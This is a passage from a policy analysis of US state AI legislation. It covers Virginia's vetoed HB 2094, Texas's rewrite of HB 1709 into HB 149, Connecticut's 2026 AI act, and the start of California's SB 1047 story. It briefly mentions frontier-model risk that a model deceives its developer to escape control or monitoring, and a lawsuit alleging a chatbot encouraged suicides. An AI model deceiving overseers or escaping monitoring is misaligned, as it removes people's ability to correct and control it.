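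Youngkin's argument about lost investment is weaker. He wrote that the bill would harm new jobs, business investment and the availability of technology in Virginia, but he gave no estimate and named no company. The duties applied to developers that offered a system in Virginia and deployers that made decisions there, so a software company that moved from Richmond to Raleigh would still have had to comply if it kept selling to Virginians. The bill gave companies more reason to stop selling a product in Virginia than to move their offices out, so his worry about the availability of technology is more plausible.

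Youngkin also called the bill a "rigid framework" for a fast-moving industry, which is only partly true. Deployers could base their risk programs on the latest version of the federal risk-management framework or an international standard, so the programs' content could change without a new statute. The scope was more rigid, because legislators wrote a list of nineteen excluded technologies into the bill, including calculators and spell-checkers, and that list will become outdated quickly.

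Youngkin cited existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel. He was right that much of the conduct was already illegal, since the bill defined algorithmic discrimination to cover only "unlawful" treatment or impact. But these laws are mostly enforced after the harm, when someone suspects discrimination and can prove it. HB 2094 would have required companies to look for it beforehand and keep records. Someone may reasonably think these requirements aren't worth the paperwork, but a ban on discrimination doesn't replace them.

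This last argument would be hard to use against a frontier bill, but opponents could easily reuse the complaints about innovation and rigidity. Youngkin warned about "stifling the AI industry" even though many of the bill's duties fell on companies that only use AI, and opponents could make the same warning about almost any AI law.

### The $30 million estimate

Commentary on the veto often included a cost estimate that Youngkin did not use. Ogletree Deakins (2025), an employment law firm, wrote that "industry analysts" expected the bill to cost AI developers nearly $30 million. National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) gives the same amount in its paragraph on the veto message, which makes the estimate look like the governor's own. Neither article names the analysts or explains the calculation.

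The closest figure with a named source is $290 million, nearly ten times as large. Kovacevich wrote that Chamber of Progress had put the cost to Virginia's "AI stakeholders" at that amount, and CIO Dive dates the analysis to February 2025. The difference may come from a misplaced decimal point, or the smaller figure may have been the developers' share of the larger one. The $290 million figure is not much easier to check than the $30 million one, because Kovacevich did not say how many companies the analysis counted or what hours and wages it assumed.

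A better-documented estimate from California shows why those details matter. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) describes how economists working for the state estimated the cost of a risk-assessment rule that resembles an impact assessment. They assumed 120 hours of work at a blended wage of $56.40, or $6,768 per business in the first year. They multiplied this by the number of businesses covered, which they put at between a quarter and all of the 52,326 subject to California's privacy law. The total ranged from $89 million to $354 million, depending only on how many businesses were counted.

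At California's price per assessment, $30 million would pay for about 4,400 assessments and $290 million for about 43,000. The number Virginia's bill would have required depended on how many companies let software make decisions without meaningful human consideration, and nobody seems to have measured that. The price is also uncertain. AEI thinks official estimates are too low and calculates that a firm hiring outside specialists would pay $17,760.

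Even if the $30 million estimate is correct, it leaves out deployers' costs. Both law firms describe it as a cost to developers, but the bill required deployers to run the risk programs and write the impact assessments. Kovacevich said each model update would add to the $290 million, so that figure is incomplete too. Neither figure counts the benefit to people who would otherwise have lost a job or a loan because of a faulty score.

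Other opponents offered figures that are hard to reconcile with $30 million. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025) warned of costs of $10,000 to $500,000 a year for a small business and more than $10 million for a large corporation. At that rate, three large corporations alone would exceed the $30 million. The range for small businesses is also too wide to be much use to a legislator, since the top is fifty times the bottom.

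The state's own expected costs are much clearer. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget reported that the attorney general's office would need three more staff, at $425,475 a year. Colorado's 2026 law came with about a ninth of that amount. The R Street Institute complained in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* that no state agency had studied the bill's wider economic impact. The criticism was fair, but it also means that no official analysis supported opponents' predictions of serious economic damage.

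### Party, Washington and the 2026 session

Partisanship is probably the simplest explanation for the veto. Youngkin vetoed 157 bills that session, and only one Republican in either chamber had voted for HB 2094 on final passage, so it had poor odds regardless of events in Colorado. He did not oppose every AI bill, though, as the title of *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* indicates.

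The new federal administration may also have pushed Youngkin toward a veto. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order in January and issued one that put innovation first, and CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* finds the criticism of HB 2094 unsurprising in that context. CIO Dive saw the same shift in Texas, where a legislator had just introduced a much lighter version of his own AI bill. But Youngkin did not mention the federal government in his veto message, so the evidence for federal influence is mostly the timing.

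Neither explanation accounts for the argument about innovation. Jared Polis, a Democrat, made much the same complaint in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and signed Colorado's bill anyway. Governors of both parties worried about innovation, though their party may well have decided how they acted on that worry.

The House sustained the veto on April 2, 2025, ending HB 2094. The Transparency Coalition said it hoped legislators would return to the issue in later sessions. The politics soon became much more favorable, as Democrats gained seats in the House that November and Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded Youngkin in January 2026. Williams Mullen's *General Assembly Hot Topic Bills* (2026) describes the 2026 session, which adjourned on March 14, as intensely focused on Democratic priorities.

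A similar bill in that session would have tested whether the innovation argument could stop a discrimination bill without a Republican governor in office. It is unclear whether one advanced or faced the same opponents, so the argument's influence in Virginia can't be separated from that of the governor's party.

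## Texas: a bill rewritten to pass

Almost every Republican in Virginia's legislature voted against that state's discrimination bill, but in Texas a Republican wrote one. Giovanni Capriglione, a state representative from suburban Dallas, previewed a draft in October 2024 and said he wanted to give other states "a red state model", according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor*. His bill, HB 1709, followed Colorado's 2024 law. After free-market groups and the technology industry attacked it, he replaced it with HB 149, which bans deliberate discrimination and drops most of the duties on private companies. Governor Greg Abbott, also a Republican, signed it in June 2025.

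### The Colorado model in a Republican state

LexisNexis' *Major AI Bill Coming to TX Next Year* (2024) predicted that the draft could become a blueprint for Republican states, as Colorado's law had for Democratic ones. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball traced the bill to a working group of policymakers from several states, convened by the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum. That would help explain why the Colorado, Virginia and Texas bills are so similar.

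Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709* required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and extended this duty to distributors, the companies that put someone else's system on the market. Developers had to give deployers a "High-Risk Report" on a system's limitations, training data and discrimination risks. Deployers had to write impact assessments on the same schedule as in Colorado.

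The bill was milder than Colorado's law in some ways. It exempted every company that the federal government counts as a small business, and it covered a system only if its output weighed more heavily than any other factor in the decision. But a deployer with reason to know that a system broke the rules had to stop using it immediately, and fines for most violations started at $50,000, ten times the minimum in the October draft. A new state AI council could also have issued rules on ethical AI development, which Ball thought would make the council the most powerful AI regulator in America.

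### Opposition from the right

The first organized attack came before Capriglione, a Republican, had filed the bill. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, two dozen signatories, mostly from free-market groups, warned legislators against "a restrictive, blue-state model". They included Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and staff of Americans for Prosperity. The signatories called Colorado's experience "instructive" because Governor Polis, a Democrat, had voiced concerns about his state's law when he signed it. They recommended Utah's lighter law as an alternative.

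The letter also said the draft would hurt small businesses, but that objection is weak against the version Capriglione filed in December, which had an exemption for them.

In January, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, made the patchwork argument. She told Meyer (2025, *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*) that anti-discrimination laws already applied to AI and that the bill would add "a third layer of regulation".

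Ball compared HB 1709 with SB 1047, the California frontier bill that Newsom had vetoed. Both relied on a duty of reasonable care, but he judged the Texas bill much more aggressive because it applied to models of any size or cost. This directly links the two kinds of bill, but in the opposite direction from the spillover claim, because Ball was measuring a discrimination bill against a frontier bill that had already failed. He also wrote that America needed "some kind of AI policy" soon, so his dislike of HB 1709 hadn't turned him against AI regulation in general.

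Some of Ball's examples read the bill too broadly. He thought an employer that used a language model to write a job description would probably need an impact assessment. But the bill required one only if the AI's output outweighed every other factor in a decision about someone's access to work, and a job description would rarely do that.

His argument about disparate impact is much better. He pointed out that if a law covered only intentional discrimination, there would be little point in making companies write documents saying they did not intend to discriminate. The duty of care and the impact assessments make sense only if the law also covers unintended harm. A legislator who dropped disparate impact would therefore have little reason to keep the paperwork, and Capriglione soon dropped both.

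Other critics wanted the bill to be tougher. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Meyer that companies could escape it "by simply assigning a human to rubber-stamp" the software's recommendations.

### The replacement

HB 1709 never got a hearing. FastDemocracy's *HB 1709* (2024) records only the bill's filing on December 23. On March 14, 2025, Capriglione filed HB 149 under the same title, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act.

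Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill ten days later, so the veto can't have caused the rewrite, but opponents of the Texas bill used it almost immediately. At the committee hearing on March 26, Czerniawski (2025), an analyst at Americans for Prosperity, described the Virginia bill as a companion to HB 1709 and quoted Youngkin's veto message. He applauded Capriglione for removing "many onerous and problematic provisions" but still asked the committee to reject HB 149. His objections included two clauses that are not in the final act, one protecting political viewpoints and one limiting how social media companies could moderate content.

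A House committee approved a revised version on April 2, according to the Texas Legislature's *Summary of Committee Action* (2025). The certified votes in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* show that the House passed the bill 146 to 3 on April 23 and the Senate passed an amended version 31 to 0 on May 23. The House accepted the Senate's changes 121 to 17 on May 30. Abbott signed the bill on June 22, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

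| Subject | HB 1709 (December 2024) | HB 149 (final act) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination | A ban on developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" |
| Disparate impact | Not mentioned, but covered wherever other law makes it illegal | Not enough by itself to show intent |
| Main exemptions | Small businesses | Insurers already subject to insurance law; federally insured banks count as compliant if they obey banking law |
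| Documents | High-Risk Report, risk policy, yearly impact assessment | None in advance; the attorney general can demand information after a complaint |
| Notice that AI is in use | Any company whose high-risk system interacts with consumers | Government agencies and health-care providers |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Fines per violation | $50,000 to $100,000; $80,000 to $200,000 for banned uses or violations that can't be fixed | $10,000 to $12,000; $80,000 to $200,000 for violations that can't be fixed |
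| State AI council | Could make rules | Can only advise, study and train |
| Regulatory sandbox | Up to 36 months of testing, free of most of the bill's own duties | Up to 36 months of testing, free of some other state laws |

Both versions had a sandbox, a program that lets companies test AI systems under relaxed rules. In HB 1709, it largely exempted companies from the bill's own requirements. HB 149 imposes few duties that companies would need relief from, so its sandbox mainly waives licensing and similar requirements in other laws. Participants must still obey the act's bans, including the one on intentional discrimination.

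The final act retains traces of the earlier approach. It presumes that a company used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", though no such requirement remains. It also protects companies that discover their own violations through testing, much as Colorado's 2024 law did. But the act prohibits discrimination only when it is intentional, and it is hard to see how a company could discover its own intent through a test.

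### One lender under both versions

A hypothetical online lender in Dallas is too large to count as a small business and approves personal loans mainly on a model's score. Of 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, it approves 600 from one and 420 from the other. The lender never gave the model anyone's ethnicity and didn't want this result. The model gives higher scores to people with a long credit history, and fewer people in the second group have one.

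HB 1709 would have covered this model, because a loan is a financial service and the score outweighs everything else. The lender would have had to assess the risk of discrimination before using the model and again every year. The bill didn't specify a method, but the obvious one is to compare approval rates. The second group's rate is 70 percent of the first's.

The lender would then have had to work out whether the gap was illegal. HB 1709 defined algorithmic discrimination as discrimination that already violated state or federal law, so the answer would have depended on how lending law treats disparate impact and on whether credit history was a justified criterion. If the gap was illegal, the lender would have had to suspend the model and notify a state authority and the affected borrowers. Otherwise, it could have kept using the model, with the analysis on file.

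HB 149 doesn't require the lender to look for the gap, and the gap alone does not put the lender in violation of the act. The result would be different if emails showed that a manager had chosen credit history to keep the second group out, and the approval rates could then support the emails as evidence. The act doesn't define intent, so it is less clear what would happen if the lender learned of the gap and kept using the model because it was profitable.

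If the lender were a federally insured bank, even the emails might not matter under this section, since the bank would only have to show that it followed banking law. The conduct could still be illegal under other laws, which HB 149 doesn't repeal. The act bans only discrimination that is already unlawful, so it mainly adds new state penalties and a way for the attorney general to investigate.

Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, note that the act expands the state's power to investigate while limiting what it can punish. After a single complaint on the state's website, the attorney general can demand a description of the lender's training data, the model's known limitations and any metrics the lender uses. A High-Risk Report would have contained much of the same information. But a lender that never compared approval rates has no comparison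 to hand over, and a rejected borrower has little reason to complain, because nobody has to tell her that a model was involved.

HB 149 is broader than its predecessor, HB 1709, in one respect. HB 1709 protected only people acting in a personal or household capacity, which left out business loans, while HB 149's ban has no such limit. Victor Vital and Alexander Clark, lawyers at Haynes Boone, imagine a start-up that receives a letter alleging intentional discrimination in its small-business loans. They emphasize documentation and internal controls, presumably because records of why a company chose a model are its best defense against a claim about intent. Some cautious lenders may therefore write something like an impact assessment anyway.

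### Why the bill changed

MultiState attributes the rewrite to industry complaints that the duties were too vague and broad. Capriglione's account is compatible with that. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "we didn't want to be overburdensome" and that he had been "listening to industry". He said Colorado regulated high-risk uses of AI, while Texas was trying to prevent and respond to harm from misuse.

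When critics attacked the first version, he defended what he later gave up, telling Pluribus News that "algorithmic biases" were among the valid reasons for Texans to demand accountability. Even the Texas Legislature's analysis of HB 149 mentions testimony that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, a kind of bias the intent test leaves out.

Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, told IAPP that Capriglione may also have scaled back the bill to placate members of Congress who wanted to ban state AI laws. This could explain some late changes, but the biggest cuts were already in the March version, and Capriglione said he had filed the bill and done most of the work before Congress raised the idea.

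Texas is a better test of the innovation argument than Virginia, because a governor's hostility to a Democratic bill can't explain the outcome. The opponents in Texas shared the sponsor's party or at least its economic views, and they still got nearly everything they wanted on discrimination. Party still mattered, because the coalition's letter was partly an argument about which states Texas should resemble. Ball also noted that disparate impact was linked to Republican anger about "DEI" and "wokeness". That anger would be hard to direct at a frontier bill.

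The conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation celebrated the House vote, calling HB 149 "pro-innovation and pro-humanity". The Transparency Coalition (TCAI), which had supported Virginia's bill, was more restrained. Its update, *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025), describes the bill's key elements as "largely limited" to government systems. By Scherer's standard, the final act is far weaker than the bill he had already found too weak. He wanted legislators to close the loophole for rubber-stamped decisions, but they removed the duties that companies would have used the loophole to avoid.

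But the legislature kept regulating AI. HB 149 bans systems intended to encourage suicide or crime, and it prohibits government agencies from using AI for social scoring. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists several other Texas laws from the same session. One requires "heightened scrutiny" of government systems that autonomously influence consequential decisions. Another bars insurance agents from letting an automated system make all or part of an adverse determination, which is stricter than HB 1709's rules for AI in consequential decisions. Texas legislators were evidently willing to restrict AI in specific settings, including some consequential decisions, but not to require companies in general to look for unintended discrimination.

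### The first year in force

Texas had brought no enforcement actions under the act by May 2026, according to Chambers, and the state had not announced a standard application portal for the sandbox. The act gave the attorney general until September 1, 2026, to put the complaint form online. Because investigations under the act start with a complaint on that form, he may have been unable to use his main new power for much of the year.

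If he did use the act, the fines could be large. Capriglione told IAPP that an insurer whose tool wrongly denied coverage to 5,000 homeowners could be liable for each denial. At the $80,000 minimum for violations that can't be fixed, the fines would total $400 million. The example is odd, though, because the discrimination ban exempts insurers that existing insurance law covers. And because the ban applies to deploying a system, a court might count one violation instead of 5,000.

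Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general, has relied on older laws in his best-known AI cases. In 2024 he settled with Pieces Technology, a health-care company, over its advertised error rates. The settlement gives some support to the argument that existing law is enough, at least for misleading advertising. It is weaker evidence that existing law can address a gap in a lender's approval rates, which customers cannot see.

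On October 23, 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, aided mass shooters and harmed children. *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (Kite, 2026) reports that he sued under consumer protection laws. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that he wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve any new OpenAI models. That is more than California's SB 53 requires of any frontier developer. Klibanoff also notes that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's Senate campaign, so the request may not reflect a settled Republican view of frontier regulation.

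Paxton lost that race, and Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, will replace him in January 2027. Johnson has listed consumer protection among his most urgent priorities, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he'll scrutinize Paxton's tenure* (2026). In *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda* (Rahman, 2026), the political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus says the attorney general has "enormous discretion" over which laws to enforce aggressively. Johnson could investigate many more companies under HB 149 than Paxton did, but he would still have to prove intent unless the legislature changes the test. Its next regular session also begins in January.

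## Connecticut: two failures, then a law without the discrimination duties

Connecticut's legislators took longer than those in Texas to drop the discrimination duties from their AI bills. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, sponsored broad AI bills in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Senate passed all three, but the first two died without a House vote because Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened to veto them. He signed the third in May 2026. The law imposes no general duty on companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it protects whistleblowers at frontier AI developers, a subject the 2025 bill did not address.

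### The 2024 bill

Maroney's first AI law, in 2023, covered only the state government's own use of AI. It also created a working group, which agreed on measures against deepfake pornography but not on rules for private companies, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) by CBIA, a Connecticut business association. Maroney still put rules for private companies into his next bill, SB 2. He had worked on them with legislators from other states, and Colorado's 2024 bill was nearly identical.

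The early version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was broader than Colorado's law in one way. It covered any condition in which an AI system materially increased the risk of "unjustified" differential treatment or impact, while Colorado's definition covered only unlawful treatment or impact. A company could have failed to meet Connecticut's standard without breaking any other law.

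A committee had also let individuals take complaints about a deployer to the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities. CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) calls this a "back-door private right of action". Senators removed it in April and left enforcement to the attorney general alone. They also postponed the start date, and companies would have had to report only discrimination that had happened, not discrimination that was reasonably likely. The amendment did not weaken the bill in every respect, since it also gave consumers a chance to appeal.

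The changes won over few opponents. Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, and Maroney said that Google had moved from opposed to neutral, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024). The Consumer Technology Association and every Republican senator remained opposed, but the bill passed the Senate 24 to 12 on April 24. Republican John Kissel warned against a "nanny state" that asked businesses whether their software had "inadvertently harmed anybody". This was partly the old complaint about disparate impact, because he objected to policing unintended harm.

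Lamont thought the bill was premature and might damage a state that was trying to build a technology sector. He wanted the federal government, or several states together, to act. *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that he argued against regulating AI state by state. Matt Ritter, the Democratic speaker of the House, did not want to call a vote while the governor was unhappy, but he said that Lamont's administration would have to threaten a veto openly. Lamont had done so by May 7, the day before the session ended.

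Governor Polis signed Colorado's law nine days later. Lamont was worried about innovation and a patchwork of state rules before any state had enacted such a law, so Colorado's troubles cannot explain Connecticut's first failure. If anything, Connecticut's rejection influenced the debate elsewhere, because ALEC Action cited it the following year when it lobbied against Virginia's bill.

### The 2025 bill, before and after the cuts

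Maroney tried again in 2025 with the same bill number. OLR's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an analysis by the legislature's research office, describes the version senators were considering in April. That version covered only unlawful discrimination, and a developer would have had to notify the attorney general only if its system had probably discriminated against at least 1,000 people. But companies would still have owed a duty of reasonable care, and deployers would have had to write impact assessments and check each system every year.

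The April version also required developers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to help other companies complete their impact assessments. This would have partly answered Dean Ball's objection that such assessments don't suit chatbots. The documentation could have helped a retailer that deliberately chose a chatbot for hiring, but not one whose manager used a chatbot without telling anyone.

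On May 14, senators cut nearly all of this. According to OLR, the cuts included the duty of reasonable care, the sections on developers and deployers, and the rules on general-purpose AI. The remaining bill was mostly about disclosure. It required companies to notify people before using a high-risk system to make a decision about them, and to give the main reasons if the decision went against them. Companies also had to let people correct wrong data and appeal a decision based on it.

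The Senate then passed the bill 32 to 4. Twelve senators had voted no a year earlier, so the cuts apparently satisfied most of the chamber's Republicans. Lamont still threatened another veto, and Ritter again declined to call a vote.

The governor's chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, said the bill would send companies the message that "you can't innovate here" (CT Mirror, 2025). He also thought a state with 1 percent of the country's population shouldn't be among the first few to regulate AI.

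So Lamont was prepared to veto a bill that no longer contained the discrimination duties. He may have disliked some of the remaining duties, such as explaining adverse decisions. But Maroney could not have resolved O'Keefe's objection by amending the bill, because O'Keefe objected to Connecticut acting early.

Parts of Maroney's program became law that year anyway, in an update to the state's privacy law. Lamont accepted these rules on automated decisions in the same session in which he blocked SB 2. The update lets people opt out of some automated decisions and question the results. In housing, they can also have wrong data corrected before the company reconsiders the decision. CT Mirror includes employment among the decisions covered, but Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, write in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* that the opt-out does not apply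 in the employment context.

### What the 2026 law requires

Maroney's third bill, SB 5, passed the Senate 32 to 4 on April 21, 2026, and the House 131 to 17 on May 1. Lamont signed it on May 27, according to the official bill history for the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), though Marmor and colleagues date the signing to May 29. The governor's office did not announce the signing until June 2. The law is Public Act 26-15, and its supporters call it the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency (CART) Act.

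| Subject | SB 2 as the Senate passed it (2025) | SB 5 as enacted (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Work, education, personal credit, housing, legal and government services | Work only |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, with more detail about the data |
| Reasons for an adverse decision | Yes | No |
| Correction and appeal | Yes, with appeals only over wrong data | No |
| Existing discrimination law | Unchanged | Using a tool is no defense for an employer |
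| Chatbots | Notice that the consumer is dealing with AI | Safety protocols for companion chatbots, with extra limits for minors |
| Young people's social media | No rules | Age checks and parental consent |
| Frontier developers | No rules | Whistleblower protection |
| Senate vote | 32 to 4 | 32 to 4 |
| House vote | None | 131 to 17 |

The employment rules apply to tools that companies deploy from October 1, 2027. If the retailer with the ranking tool opens a shop in Hartford, it must tell each applicant in writing, before deciding on her application, that it uses the tool, what the tool is called and what it is for. The notice must also state what kinds of personal data the tool will process, where the data comes from and how the tool will assess it. The vendor must give the retailer the information it needs for the notices, and can agree by contract to send them itself.

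A tool falls under these rules if its output "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision. The retailer has to give notice before the decision is made, when it can't yet know whether the tool will alter the outcome, so a cautious retailer will probably notify every applicant.

If the retailer rejects her, the act doesn't require it to explain why. Maroney told Pluribus News, in *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*, that he had included a duty to explain adverse decisions but removed it at the request of the governor's office. The duty is not in the final text, though Marmor and colleagues list it among the act's requirements. The act also gives her no right to human review, which Colorado's replacement law from the same month provides. Connecticut's law therefore gives individuals weaker rights than both Colorado's law and the SB 2 that Lamont had refused to sign.

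Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, according to Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases*.

The act's rules for companion chatbots, which imitate human conversation and keep up a relationship with the user, take effect on January 1, 2027. Operators must detect signs that a user might commit suicide or violence and refer the user to help, with a more specific referral if the signs recur. The chatbot must not claim to be human. If an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take measures against romantic or sexual conversation and against tricks to keep the user talking, such as pretending to be lonely when a child wants to log off.

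The labeling rules for synthetic media took effect on October 1, 2026. They apply to publicly available generators of images, audio or video with more than a million users a month, and exclude text. The provider must embed data in each file that lets people check whether the provider's system made or altered the file, as far as this is commercially and technically reasonable.

The youth provisions are mostly about social media. A platform must verify users' ages and get a parent's permission before showing a minor an addictive algorithmic feed. It can't send minors notifications between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m., and by default it must limit their use of personalized feeds to an hour a day, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). Digital-rights groups objected that platforms would have to collect more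 data about everyone to find out who is a child.

### The discrimination rules that remain

The act never defines "algorithmic discrimination" and gives companies no duty to prevent it, but it does change the law on discrimination by software. Marmor and colleagues, who note that the term had drawn legal challenges elsewhere, write that the act "does not address 'algorithmic discrimination'". They are right about the missing definition and duty, but their wording could lead an employer to think the act leaves discrimination law unchanged.

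Connecticut law already prohibited employers from refusing to hire someone because of race, sex, age and other traits. Under Public Act 26-15, since October 1, 2026, an employer's use of an automated tool "shall not be a defense" against a complaint of such discrimination. The same rule applies to complaints about sexual orientation and civil union status. If the retailer's tool marks down applicants because of their age, the retailer cannot defend itself by arguing that it relied on the tool.

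An employer probably couldn't have relied on that argument before, either. The second half of the rule may have more practical effect. It lets the state's human rights commission or a court consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. Employers don't have to test, but testing can help the case of one that fixed a problem it found, and hurt the case of one that found a large gap between men and women and ignored it.

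The act does not address disparate impact separately, so a claim based on an unintended gap depends on how the older law treats such claims. The no-defense clause covers only employers. Legislators did not add it to the sections of Connecticut's discrimination law that cover employment agencies and unions.

In 2024, senators barred people from taking complaints under SB 2 to the human rights commission, which relieved the business association. The 2026 act still sends disputes over hiring software to that commission, where an applicant can bring her own complaint. But she has to allege discrimination that was already illegal before the act, and can't complain there about a missing notice or assessment.

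Connecticut senators removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination in May 2025 because they were trying to make the bill acceptable to Lamont. A federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's law almost a year later, so Colorado's legal trouble did not prompt the removal.

### Why the third bill passed

Narrowing the bill's duties was probably necessary for it to pass, though narrowing hadn't been enough the year before. CT Mirror (2026) reports that the bill mostly avoided new requirements for the state's businesses, the kind that had stopped the earlier bills. Several House Republicans said it had dealt with many of their worries about small companies. But the 2025 bill had also lost its most burdensome duties, and it failed after getting exactly the same Senate vote as the 2026 bill.

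The clearest change between the two votes was Lamont's part in the bill. In 2026 he had requested his own legislation on a regulatory sandbox, chatbots and young people's use of social media. Maroney merged much of it into SB 5, so the governor could no longer veto Maroney's rules without also losing his own. The House had twice declined to vote because of a veto threat, and it voted as soon as there was a deal. CT Mirror draws the same connection. I think Lamont's involvement was the main reason the bill passed.

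Child safety made that deal easier to defend. The governor's announcement of the signing opens with social media addiction and turns to hiring only later. Maroney's case for the bill also led with chatbots, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (2026). Yet Bill Buckbee, a Republican representative, said the effort to pass youth rules felt "more like theater", and some parents thought the state was interfering in family decisions. These rules probably mattered mainly because Lamont wanted them.

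A change in public opinion is harder to establish. Some Republicans did sound different, including Joe Hoxha, a representative from Bristol, who said he didn't want to wait for the federal government, state government, regulators or the free market. Lamont, who had preferred federal or multi-state action in 2024, said in 2026 that "we can no longer wait for Washington", though he was talking about children and digital tools. Remarks by politicians explaining a vote are weak evidence of what the public thought.

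Davis Polk also notes that Connecticut's legislators could borrow heavily from existing laws in California, New York and elsewhere, so O'Keefe's worry about going early had lost much of its force. Those laws should have strengthened the patchwork argument, because there were now more state laws to conflict with, but Lamont signed the bill anyway.

The old arguments persisted. NetChoice warned of "an unsustainable patchwork of state laws" and advised waiting for a federal framework. The Senate Republican leader, Stephen Harding, said that regulation "should be done at the federal level", but he voted for the bill. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) names the four senators who voted no, and Harding is not among them.

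### A frontier provision in the same bill

The whistleblower section uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, and the same computing-power threshold to decide which developers it covers. If employees responsible for managing such risks report what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public, these developers may not punish them for it. These employees include people who work on the risk that a model will deceive its developer to escape control or monitoring.

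Developers above SB 53's revenue threshold must also set up an anonymous channel for employee reports by January 1, 2027. They must update the reporting employee on any investigation and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any executive accused in it.

Legislators dropped the duties to prevent discrimination and added a rule on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a simple spillover. If the fights over SB 2 had turned Connecticut's politicians against AI regulation in general, this rule should have been hard to pass, because it had the same sponsor as the failed bills and needed the same governor's signature. Familiar trade groups objected again, but their reported objections were not about frontier models. CCIA complained about the effect on customer service chats, productivity software and safety technologies.

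The section requires very little of developers, though. Unlike California's SB 53, it does not make them publish a safety framework or report incidents to the state, and its maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation rather than $1 million. California already had whistleblower protections for frontier developers, so the extra cost to a company operating in both states is probably small. Many legislators may have voted for the bill because of its children's provisions or job training and given no thought to frontier models.

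The section may also once have been stronger. Marmor and colleagues describe a duty to act immediately to eliminate dangers that employees report, but the final act has no such duty. Their summary includes other provisions missing from the final text, so it may reflect an earlier draft. If so, legislators weakened the frontier rules as well, but that would not show that the fight over discrimination caused the change.

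Two other parts of the act could lead to more demanding rules. From July 2027, the state is to run a pilot program in which up to five independent organizations check AI models against safety standards. Developers can choose whether to participate, and could use a successful check as evidence if they are sued for injury or property damage. The act also creates a working group to propose legislation on general-purpose models, with a report due by February 1, 2027. A proposal that imposed real costs on frontier developers would be much harder for Lamont to accept than the whistleblower section was.

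## California: frontier bills and automated-decision bills in one legislature

California's legislators debated frontier bills and discrimination bills in the same sessions, and the same Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, decided whether to sign those that passed. Comparing the two kinds of bill within California therefore avoids some of the differences, such as the governor's party, that make Virginia hard to compare with Connecticut. If opposition to discrimination bills had turned into opposition to AI regulation in general, both kinds should have struggled at the same times.

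California's frontier bills and automated-decision bills often had different outcomes. In August 2024, legislators passed SB 1047, a frontier bill, while AB 2930, an algorithmic-discrimination bill, died without a Senate floor vote. In autumn 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another frontier bill, and two weeks later vetoed SB 7, a bill on workplace algorithms.

### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to give the attorney general a safety plan and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held a developer liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public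 safety. Wiener's concerns included cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024).

OpenAI opposed the bill. The technology industry lobbied intensely against it and called it an innovation killer, as Brice reports in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

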